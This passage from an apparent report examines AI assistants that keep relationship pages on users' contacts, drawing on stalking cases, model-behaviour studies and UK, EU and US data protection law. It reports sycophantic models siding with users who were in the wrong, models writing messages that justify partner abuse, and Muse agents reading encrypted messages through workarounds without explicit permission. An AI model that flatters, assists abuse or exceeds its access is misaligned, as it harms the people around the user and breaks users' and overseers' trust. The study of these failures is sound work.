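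Outsiders would find no incriminating sentence in the files, and Ana could not tell from one recommendation whether the assistant had considered her interests or the fee. An auditor could randomly change the fees on similar products and check whether the recommendations changed with them, much as the researchers did with the books. This test would require the provider's cooperation, which is why Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits and a mandatory separation between recommendations and commercial aims.

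## Users who turn an assistant against people they know

A relationship graph can also help its own user harm the people in it. No known court case has involved such a graph, but several people have talked to chatbots while stalking or threatening someone, and their cases give some idea of what an assistant contributes.

The best-documented case is that of Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster from near Pittsburgh, whom a federal grand jury indicted on 14 counts in December 2025. Prosecutors accused him of harassing 11 women from at least five states, many of whom he had tried to meet at gyms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2025, *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats*). They allege that he followed the women, turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, and posted their pictures, names and locations online.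 They also allege that he talked of breaking the women's jaws and fingers, and violated protection orders that two of them had obtained.

Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, so most of this is no longer only an allegation. The indictment also accused him of trying to get women fired, but the prosecutors' announcement of the plea, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026), does not repeat that accusation. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reported in October that a judge had sentenced him to nearly four years.

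ChatGPT's part is much less certain. According to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, Dadig called it his "therapist" and "best friend" on his podcast. He said it had told him to keep messaging women and to go where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities. The indictment also describes ChatGPT encouraging him to continue the podcast because angry listeners would bring in money. Most of this seems to be Dadig's own account of what ChatGPT wrote, and he had an obvious reason to claim it had encouraged him. His guilty plea covers his conduct toward the women and doesn't establish what ChatGPT told him. The legal website FindLaw notes that OpenAI was not a defendant and that prosecutors did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

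Prosecutors did not show that a relationship graph was involved. The advice Dadig described was general encouragement that ChatGPT could have given without knowing anything about the women.

### Other cases from 2026

Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, gave ChatGPT information about his former girlfriend and described in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and murder her, according to Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026). He also said that he had bought weapons and was watching her schedule (El Imparcial's *Hombre de Florida usó ChatGPT para describir cómo asesinaría a su exnovia*, 2026). He had learned her schedule by himself, so the clearest effect of his using ChatGPT was that OpenAI's safety systems detected the conversations and the company reported him to the FBI. Zhou pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with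 an electronic tag for two years and a ban on contacting her or owning weapons.

*First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes that included threats, as well as real and AI-generated sexual images of numerous victims. His was the first sentencing under a US law against publishing intimate images without consent. The case involved AI image generation rather than an assistant's memory.

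The case of Jason Leidel, a US Navy officer, best shows why relationships matter to a harasser, although it involved no reported use of AI. Leidel was sentenced to 41 months for cyberstalking his former wife and her boyfriend. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he repeatedly emailed false allegations to get her fired from her teaching job and to have her and their children evicted. To do this, he had to know whom she depended on for her income and her home.

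### What a graph would add

A relationship graph would probably have contained little about women Dadig had only just met. These graphs hold the most information about people who once trusted the user, such as partners, relatives and close friends.

Suppose Nina's former boyfriend has an assistant like Muse. It has read two years of her messages to him, so its page on her covers her job, her worries and the people she relies on. The page can stay current even after she stops answering him. If a mutual friend writes to him that Nina is working nights again, the assistant may add this at its next update without his asking. Blocking him wouldn't prevent this, because people they both know could still write to him.

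The page could also show who supports her. Isolating someone from friends and family is a central part of coercive control, in which an abusive partner uses surveillance and rules to wear down another person's freedom. The former boyfriend would learn from a record of the group's alliances and quarrels that Ana is close to Nina and that relations with Greg are strained. This would put Ana at some risk too, because people who harass a former partner may also target those who help, as Leidel did with his former wife's boyfriend.

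A hostile user could also ask the assistant how to influence Nina. Muse's "Strengthening" category is meant to help users support people, but he could use a note of what reassures her to work out what to threaten. If he says he is worried about her, the assistant might not recognize that he means harm.

Tests suggest that some assistants would help even with an openly abusive request. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six systems with 1,600 prompts each, all requesting a short message that justified digital abuse to the person suffering it. The abuse included tracking, threats and the misuse of intimate images. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Mistral Small and Qwen 3 Next each refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them. Claude complied with 3.4%, usually after a warning.

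The researchers then gave each system 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how the user described the target, for example as "my wife" or "a stranger". When the target was a partner, ChatGPT and Claude were both more likely to comply, one by a factor of 4.4 and the other by 10.8. Most of the pairs came from kinds of request that had already got past a refusal, so the ratios may not hold for abusive requests in general. The tests date from December 2025, and newer models may be stricter.

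A relationship graph would identify the target as the user's wife even if he didn't mention it. On this evidence, this could make the assistant less likely to refuse. The graph might also include a record of her asking him to stop, which should make the assistant more likely to refuse. A test could easily compare the two effects by giving a model the same request with and without a page containing this information.

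### When a partner reads the victim's graph

An abuser may learn more from the victim's graph than from his own. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), by the same three researchers, notes that much coercive control now happens through ordinary technology. An abuser whom the victim trusts can use features built for convenience to monitor her. He may have set up her phone or know her passcode, so he doesn't need to break into anything.

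Suppose Ana's partner is controlling and can unlock her phone. He could already read her messages, but reading a year of them would take days, and he might miss what mattered. He could learn from her graph within minutes whom she confides in and what she has said about him. The graph might also contain things she had told only the assistant, perhaps because she thought it safer than texting a friend. The assistant would answer his questions as if he were Ana.

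Deleting a conversation might not protect her, because assistants in the *FORGETMENOT* audit still revealed some details that the researchers had deleted. A partner who checks the phone regularly might also notice that something was missing and demand an explanation.

Encryption would not stop a partner who is using Ana's phone. Nina could also be exposed. If Nina had told her sister Ana where she was staying to avoid her own former boyfriend, Nina's safety would depend partly on who could pick up Ana's phone.

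### Assistants that side with the user

Most people who consult an assistant about a quarrel don't want to hurt anyone, but they may still get advice that is unfair to the other person. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. The test used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts.

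The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the possibly harmful acts. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was "48% higher". The paper's chart suggests a difference of 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. If the 48% is a relative increase, their rate was about 58%.

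In the headline finding, AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is probably also a difference in percentage points. The rates for advice and harmful acts exclude the majority of answers, which took no explicit position. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice counted.

The Reddit result could reflect poor judgement rather than favouritism. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the models had to give a one-word verdict, and a coin toss would also have cleared half of the posters. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to compare these verdicts with the models' verdicts on posters whom the forum had cleared.

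Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real past conflict with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as justified in half of the conversations and as unjustified in the other half. On seven-point scales, those whose model had sided with them rated themselves 1.04 points (25%) more in the right and 0.49 points (10%) less willing to apologise or make amends than the other participants.

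The effects were larger when people read a single AI reply about an imagined dispute. In their letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received a critical one.

The experiments had no neutral group, so these differences do not show how much flattery alone affected people. Critical answers may account for some of the gap by making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues say that readers often took attempts at neutral answers as approval.

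Participants rated the supportive answers as better and were 13% more likely to want to use the model again. A provider that trains its assistant on user ratings could therefore make it more one-sided without intending to.

### A record written from one side

Supportive answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. After a single conversation like this, Nina may not get an apology. If the assistant also stores its conclusions, it starts the next conversation from them.

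Suppose Ana and Nina quarrel ten times over several years, and each is in the wrong five times. Ana asks her assistant about every quarrel. It sides with her whenever she is right and, as in the Reddit test, about half the time when she is wrong. Nina's page will then list her as at fault in seven or eight of the ten quarrels, although she was at fault in only five.

Ana's habits could distort the page further. People ask for advice after an argument, so the page would contain more of Nina's bad days than her good ones. A friend listening to Ana might remember the good days, or call Nina and hear her version. For Nina's side, the assistant has at most her messages to Ana, some written in anger.

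The distortion could be worse when the user is abusive. Abusers often present themselves as the injured party. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which this made observers find the victim less believable and the abuser less abusive. If Nina's former boyfriend tells his assistant for months that she is cruel and unstable, her page may describe her that way. The assistant could then help him pressure her while treating him as the victim.

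No published study appears to have tested whether memory worsens one-sided advice in this way. Cheng and colleagues studied models that began without a record of earlier quarrels. A longer record could also improve the advice if it included times when Ana was wrong and later admitted it.

### The case against restrictions

A defender of these assistants could fairly say that users already know most of what is in their graphs. Ana knows that Nina works nights, and Leidel knew where his former wife worked. The four men did serious harm without a relationship graph, so there is no evidence yet that one would have made their crimes worse.

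This argument is good for facts the user remembers, but weaker for things the user skimmed, forgot or never connected, such as an old message that explains a recent quarrel. It doesn't apply to a partner reading someone else's graph.

Remembering what friends need is usually kind. Someone who asks how to cheer up a sister who works night shifts is far more likely to want to help her than to threaten her. An assistant that treated every such question as suspicious would insult many well-meaning users for each malicious one it stopped.

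The strongest objection to restrictions is that they could block victims' requests. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may ask when he will be out, what makes him angry and which of his relatives might help her. An abuser could ask almost the same questions about her. Because every abusive relationship has a victim as well as an abuser, a filter that reacts to words such as "control" or "afraid" might refuse as many victims as abusers. According to World Health Organization figures that Lyu and colleagues cite, about one in four women who have ever had a partner have experienced partner violence, so many of an assistant's users will have experienced it.

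Victims of technology-facilitated abuse already get poor answers from language models. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), as summarised by Lyu and colleagues, experts reviewed four models and judged most of their answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. Critical safety warnings were missing from 60% of the answers.

A refusal can still be the right response to a victim. *Same violence, different answer* tested seven models in nine languages on versions of a request from a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location. She asks for help writing him a letter that apologises for having said no and accepts all the blame. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese, and some of them challenged the boyfriend's demand in their advice but gave in to it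 in the letter.

The researchers wanted a model to decline the letter but continue the conversation, calling the boyfriend's behaviour controlling and telling her she was not to blame. This also complicates the obvious remedy for sycophancy, which is to make assistants present the other person's side. That would often help after an ordinary quarrel, but a woman who already blames herself for her partner's behaviour does not need to hear his side.

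### Whom each safeguard protects

The table compares possible safeguards. Its entries are judgements based on the cases and studies above, because no trial has compared these safeguards in an assistant with a relationship graph.

| Safeguard | Whom it protects | Whom it obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing help with threats, tracking or coercion | Contacts, when the request is explicit | Victims who describe the same behaviour in asking for help |
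| Reporting credible threats to the police | Contacts in immediate danger | Users who are venting or writing fiction, and anyone who wants a private conversation |
| Keeping no notes on contacts' weaknesses or conflicts | Contacts, and users whose partners read their phones | Users who want to support a friend, and victims who need a record of abuse |
| Requiring a separate password for the pages | Users whose partners can unlock their phones, and their contacts | Users who forget it; it fails if a partner forces them to reveal it |
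| Raising the other person's point of view | Contacts, in ordinary quarrels | Victims who already blame themselves |
| Showing contacts their own pages | Contacts with something to correct | Victims who have written about an abuser |

Refusing explicit requests is easy to justify, because few people have a good reason to ask for a message defending their tracking of someone. The two systems that refused most of the requests in December 2025 show that assistants can do this. But refusal does little to stop a user who hides his purpose, and it doesn't remove anything from the graph.

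Reporting worked in Zhou's case, but one success doesn't show how many threats OpenAI misses or how many harmless users it reports. Reporting also conflicts with the encryption Meta has promised for Muse, which would stop Meta's staff from looking through a user's machine for evidence of a threat.

A separate password would be a minor inconvenience for most users and would protect against a partner who merely picks up the phone. Assistants would also have to stop revealing the pages' contents in ordinary answers, because otherwise the partner could get them by asking.

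Keeping fewer notes would protect the most people. An assistant could remember Nina's birthday and nut allergy but leave out her debts, fears and quarrels unless Ana asked it to record them. Ana would lose some thoughtful reminders. A victim could still keep a dated record of a partner's threats, which might help her get a protection order, but she would need somewhere safe to store it.

Showing contacts the pages about them seems the fairest way to fix a one-sided record. If the provider did this for everyone, Nina could correct what her former boyfriend's assistant had concluded about her, but he could also read what she had told her assistant about him.

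## The UK regulator, Muse and the rights of people who never signed up

In Britain and the European Union, Nina may already have a right to see the page about her. Data protection law there covers anyone the data is about, including people who have never dealt with the company that holds it. Regulators have not yet decided how this applies to an assistant's notes on its user's friends and relatives.

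### The regulators' first statements

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, responded to Muse on 24 November 2026, the day it launched there. In *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), ICO chief executive Paul Arnold wrote that the office had made clear to Meta before the launch that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The mention of "the wider public" is the part that matters to Nina.

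Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. But nearly all the feedback will come from users, because non-users like Nina can't complain about pages they don't know exist. The ICO would learn more about their position by asking Meta how many non-users have pages and how many have asked to see them. Meta could presumably leave the scheme, but the ICO would still have legal powers to demand information and to fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

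TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’* reported that British regulators had worked with Meta to ensure that Muse complies with privacy law. But Arnold wrote only that Meta is responsible for complying, and made no finding on whether it does. He also did not say whether Meta must tell Nina about her page, or delete it if she asks.

He also left open who the controller of Nina's page is, meaning who decides why and how her data is processed. In a call for evidence on AI agents, which will feed into a statutory code, the ICO had asked the industry who counts as controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The call closed four days before Muse arrived.

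Arnold's statement refers to the initial expectations for consumer agents that the ICO published in November to remind developers of their existing duties. A January ICO report had described some of these duties. According to a summary of the report on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, companies should identify themselves, explain how and why they use people's data, and tell people their rights. They should work out how to do this before they start processing the data. In October, Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

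Two other British regulators commented on launch day. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* that the Competition and Markets Authority had persuaded Meta to make its terms fairer. The fairer terms help Ana but not Nina, who has no contract with Meta. The British version can't read bank statements at first, because Meta has promised to consult regulators and get any licences it needs before connecting Muse to banks. Muse could still learn about the 800 from Joel's email.

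Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta for the whole EU because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, the commission raised the problem that people who write to someone who uses an agent probably don't know that the agent exists. It also disclosed that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents. The commission told them that this would break the law, and they promised not to do it.

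Muse launched in the EU three days later. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that Meta excludes interactions containing private messages from training, but that the setting allowing training on other interactions is on by default. Nina's text about Greg should therefore not be used for training, but Ana's typed remark that Nina is "worn out" may be, because Ana wrote it to Muse and it isn't a private message in the ordinary sense.

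The Irish statement deals with training. The Data Protection Commission is still assessing other issues with agents, so it has neither approved nor objected to Muse reading Nina's text and keeping a page on her.

### Ana is probably exempt

Data protection law does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who kept a birthday list would have the legal duties of a company. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly.

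In 2003 the court ruled on the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had published web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. She described their hobbies and family circumstances, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. The court held that the exemption covers private and family life, and that publishing information to an unlimited number of people on the internet falls outside it.

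After repeated attacks on his house, František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera that also recorded the street and the entrance to the house opposite. He did not publish the footage. It helped to identify two suspects, one of whom complained about the filming. The court ruled in 2014 that using a camera that covers public space is not a "purely" personal activity, even when someone does it to protect their family. It also accepted that writing letters and keeping an address book are personal activities, even if they concern other people's private lives.

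The case closest to a relationship graph concerned Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, who made notes on people they had visited, including their beliefs and family circumstances, as reminders for the next visit. The people described didn't know about the notes. In 2018 the court held that the exemption did not apply, because door-to-door preaching goes beyond the preacher's private life.

Ana's notes on her sister look more like an address book than any of these. She hasn't published them, and she got the information from ordinary correspondence. She would probably lose the exemption if she posted Nina's page online or used Muse to manage customers. If she only asked Muse how to cheer Nina up, Nina could not rely on data protection law against her. Laws on harassment and misuse of private information would still apply to a user with worse intentions.

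### Why Meta may not be

The exemption covers the individual. Recital 18 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its rules, states that the law still applies to companies that "provide the means" for personal activities. Britain kept both the exemption and the recital when it left the EU.

That doesn't settle Nina's case, because a company can provide the means as either a controller or a processor. A processor handles data on someone else's instructions and has to keep it secure, but requests for access, correction or deletion go to the controller. If Meta were only Ana's processor and Ana were exempt, Nina would formally have these rights but no controller to exercise them against.

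The best evidence that Meta is a controller is the instructions it gave Muse. Meta decided that Muse should keep a page for every person in a user's life, chose the headings and set the hourly revision that Tech Times UK described. Ana may not know the pages exist, so it is hard to argue that Meta makes them on her instructions. The case that Meta is a controller is weaker if Ana types "remember that Nina can't eat nuts", because Meta is then storing something she asked it to store. Meta could therefore be the controller for some lines on a page and only the processor for others.

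In its report on AI agents, the ICO lists the division of controller and processor responsibilities among the new risks of such systems, but insists that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or use. Encrypting the pages might not release Meta from this responsibility. In the Finnish case, the court held that the religious community was jointly responsible for the preachers' notes even though it had no access to them.

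### The WhatsApp precedent

In 2021 Ireland's regulator fined Meta's WhatsApp €225 million for failing to explain properly how it used people's data. Of this, €75 million was for failing to inform people who had never signed up for the service.

WhatsApp users could let the app upload the phone numbers in their address books to find out which contacts had accounts. WhatsApp turned the numbers of people without accounts into codes, deleted the originals, and kept the codes so that it could connect people if they joined later. It argued that it did this as a processor for its users, and that a phone number alone did not identify anyone.

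The Irish regulator rejected both arguments. A user decided only whether to turn the feature on, while WhatsApp decided what to collect, what to do with it and why. The regulator also found that a phone number is personal data because someone can trace it to its owner, even if the company holding it doesn't know the owner's name.

The regulator had been willing to accept that the codes were anonymous, because several phone numbers could share one code. Other national regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board, which settles their disputes, overruled the regulator. WhatsApp stored each code alongside the users who had the number in their address books, and the board reasoned that this pattern of connections could help to identify the number's owner. Narayanan and Shmatikov had exploited the same weakness in networks without names.

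Nina's case against Meta is stronger on both points. Her page has her name on it and records whether she is tired or in debt, which WhatsApp never recorded about non-users. The remedy in the WhatsApp case was modest, however. WhatsApp had to publish information where non-users could easily find it, but did not have to contact each of them.

The case is also still in dispute. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the board's decision. The court dismissed the case in December 2022 without considering the merits, because it held that WhatsApp could not challenge the decision directly. The Court of Justice reversed this in February 2026 and sent the case back. It ruled that WhatsApp could sue, but did not decide whether the board was right about non-users. In a separate case in 2025, the Court of Justice held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it.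 That may help WhatsApp with the codes, but it would hardly help Meta with a page headed "Nina". The ICO can take the Irish decision into account but doesn't have to follow it.

### What Nina could ask for

Suppose Nina lives in Leeds and has no Muse account, and that Meta is the controller of her page. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a company that gets someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month who it is, what it is doing with the data, its legal basis and where it got the data. Meta could try to rely on an exception for cases where this would take disproportionate effort, but it would then have to make the information public.

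Nina would learn from a public notice that Muse keeps pages on users' relatives, but not that it keeps one on her. An individual notice would let her know that, but it would also reveal that Ana uses Muse and has connected her messages to it. Sending one to Greg would be even worse, because he might wonder why an assistant used by his employee's sister has information about him.

If Nina suspects that there is a page about her, she can ask for a copy under Article 15, but she first has to show who she is. A code sent to her phone would prove that she controls the number in Ana's contacts, but not that she is the "N" in Joel's email or the "Nina from nights" in a colleague's account. A lax check could let her former boyfriend get the page by posing as her. In 2019 the researcher James Pavur sent requests in his fiancée's name, with her agreement, and about a quarter of the companies that held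 data on her handed it over without properly checking who was asking.

Meta would then have to find the page. Data Protection Report (2026), another legal blog, notes in its summary of the ICO's January report that complex data flows can make it hard to find or amend one person's data. To answer Nina fully, Meta would have to search millions of separate machines and combine everything they hold on her, which the separation is supposed to prevent. British law now requires only a reasonable and proportionate search. If Meta encrypts the machines as promised, it may be unable to search them at all.

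The page is also partly about Ana, because it records what she thinks of her sister and perhaps what she has said in anger. The right to a copy must not harm other people's rights, and British law lets a company withhold information about another person when it would be unreasonable to disclose it without that person's consent. Removing Ana's name would achieve little, because Nina would still recognise her sister. A fair compromise might be to give Nina the facts recorded about her, such as the supposed debt, and leave out Ana's confidences, but somebody would have to separate the two on each page.

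Correction is simpler if the entry is plainly false. If Nadia owes the 800, for example, Nina can ask Meta to correct her page. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that an assistant's saved memory may resemble a conventional database, subject to duties of access, correction and deletion, more than it resembles the contents of a trained model. A note that Ana thinks Nina is worn out is harder to correct. The Court of Justice has held that opinions about a person are personal data too, but the note is accurate if Ana does think so. Nina could ask Meta to add her own statement, so that the page at least includes her view.

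Meta has a month to answer a request, or up to three months for a complicated one. Even if Meta makes the correction, a later update could restore the debt from Joel's email. To prevent this, Muse would have to store the correction and give it priority over the email.

Erasure has the same problem, and Nina also needs a legal ground for it, such as Meta no longer needing the data or never having had a right to it. Data is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the ICO regards this as an open problem, although ten developers, including Meta, have made or promised changes to how they handle personal data.

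Nina's most promising right is probably the right to object. If Meta keeps her page because of its own or Ana's "legitimate interests", Nina can object on grounds relating to her situation without showing that anything on the page is wrong. Meta must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Ana's wish to remember her sister's birthday might be a good enough reason to keep the date, but keeping a guess about Nina's finances would be much harder to justify.

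### If Nina lived in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by the campaign group's lawyer Calli Schroeder, criticises Muse as a product that serves Meta's desire for personal data, and warns that the word "agent" may lead people to assume it has a duty to act in the user's best interest. If Muse has no duty to act in Ana's best interest, it certainly has none to act in Nina's.

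About twenty states have general privacy laws, and the wording matters a great deal to non-users. In California, Nina could ask a large company what it has collected about her and have mistakes corrected. Loomba and Leong note that the state's law also treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so "short of money" could count. But the right to deletion covers only information the company collected from her, and Meta got most of Nina's page from Ana. Virginia's law would suit her much better because it extends deletion to data obtained about a person.

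Washington State has a stricter law on health data that also covers information inferred from other facts. It requires consent to collect more than is necessary for a service the person has requested, and it lets people sue. Nina has requested nothing from Meta. If "worn out" on her page were taken to mean she was ill, this law might give her a stronger claim than California's.

People who never signed up can also sue under wiretapping laws, as people without Gmail accounts did when Google scanned emails they had sent to Gmail users. Under a settlement approved in 2018, Google agreed to stop scanning incoming mail for advertising purposes before it reached the recipient's inbox. The settlement did not establish that the scanning was illegal. Nina would have a harder case if Muse read her message only after Ana had received it.

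### The objection about email and address books

In Public Citizen's *Meta Must Put Consent Before AI Data Collection*, organisations urged Mark Zuckerberg to let people choose whether AI systems may use their identity, likeness, voice and personal experiences. They were writing about an image generator, also called Muse, that Meta had withdrawn, but the principle would also cover Nina's page. She has no such choice at present. Krištopaitytė (2026) writes in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that there is "no way to opt out".

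Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), which announces the EU launch, repeats that users control what Muse can access. *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) objects that such controls are of little use to people who don't understand them. They are even less useful to people who can't operate them.

A better defence of Muse is that a rule requiring every contact's consent would also make email and address books unlawful. An email provider stores what Joel writes about Nina, indexes it for search and scans it for spam, without asking either of them. The rule would also have absurd results. If four million users have 150 contacts each, Meta would have to send 600 million requests, and a woman who wanted to keep notes on a violent husband would need his permission.

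This is a strong argument against a universal consent rule, but European law doesn't contain one. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can instead rely on legitimate interests, if the processing is necessary for those interests and the other person's interests don't outweigh them. The other person's reasonable expectations count in that balance. Joel expects Ana's email provider to store his message and let her search for it, but he probably doesn't expect Meta's software to write a summary of what his friendship with Ana "appears to need".

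The comparison with email also assumes that people know roughly what happens to a message on the channel they choose. Hutchinson cites a Reuters report that Muse agents had used workarounds to read messages in encrypted apps such as Signal, even without explicit permission. If Nina had moved to Signal to keep her troubles between herself and her sister, she would have had good reason to feel deceived.

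The objection is strongest for health data. Under the GDPR, legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing it, and the most likely alternative for a company like Meta is the person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this means Muse needs a dinner guest's consent before it notes a nut allergy, one of the most useful and least objectionable things it could remember. Ordinary emails also contain plenty of health news, and regulators have not generally demanded consent from everyone mentioned in them. Regulators will need either to treat a note that Ana asks for as her own, or to explain why an allergy in a relationship graph is different from one in an email.

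An opt-out would avoid most of these difficulties. Nina could register her phone number and email address with Meta after confirming them with a code, and every Muse would then keep her name and contact details but write no page about her. Ana could still type her own notes, and so could a victim who needed a record of threats. Each machine could check the list itself, so Meta would not have to search anyone's pages. The main drawback is that Meta would have to keep a list of everyone who opted out, and the WhatsApp decision suggests that even a coded list could be personal data. The opt-out also wouldn't protect Greg, because Ana's Muse has only his first name.
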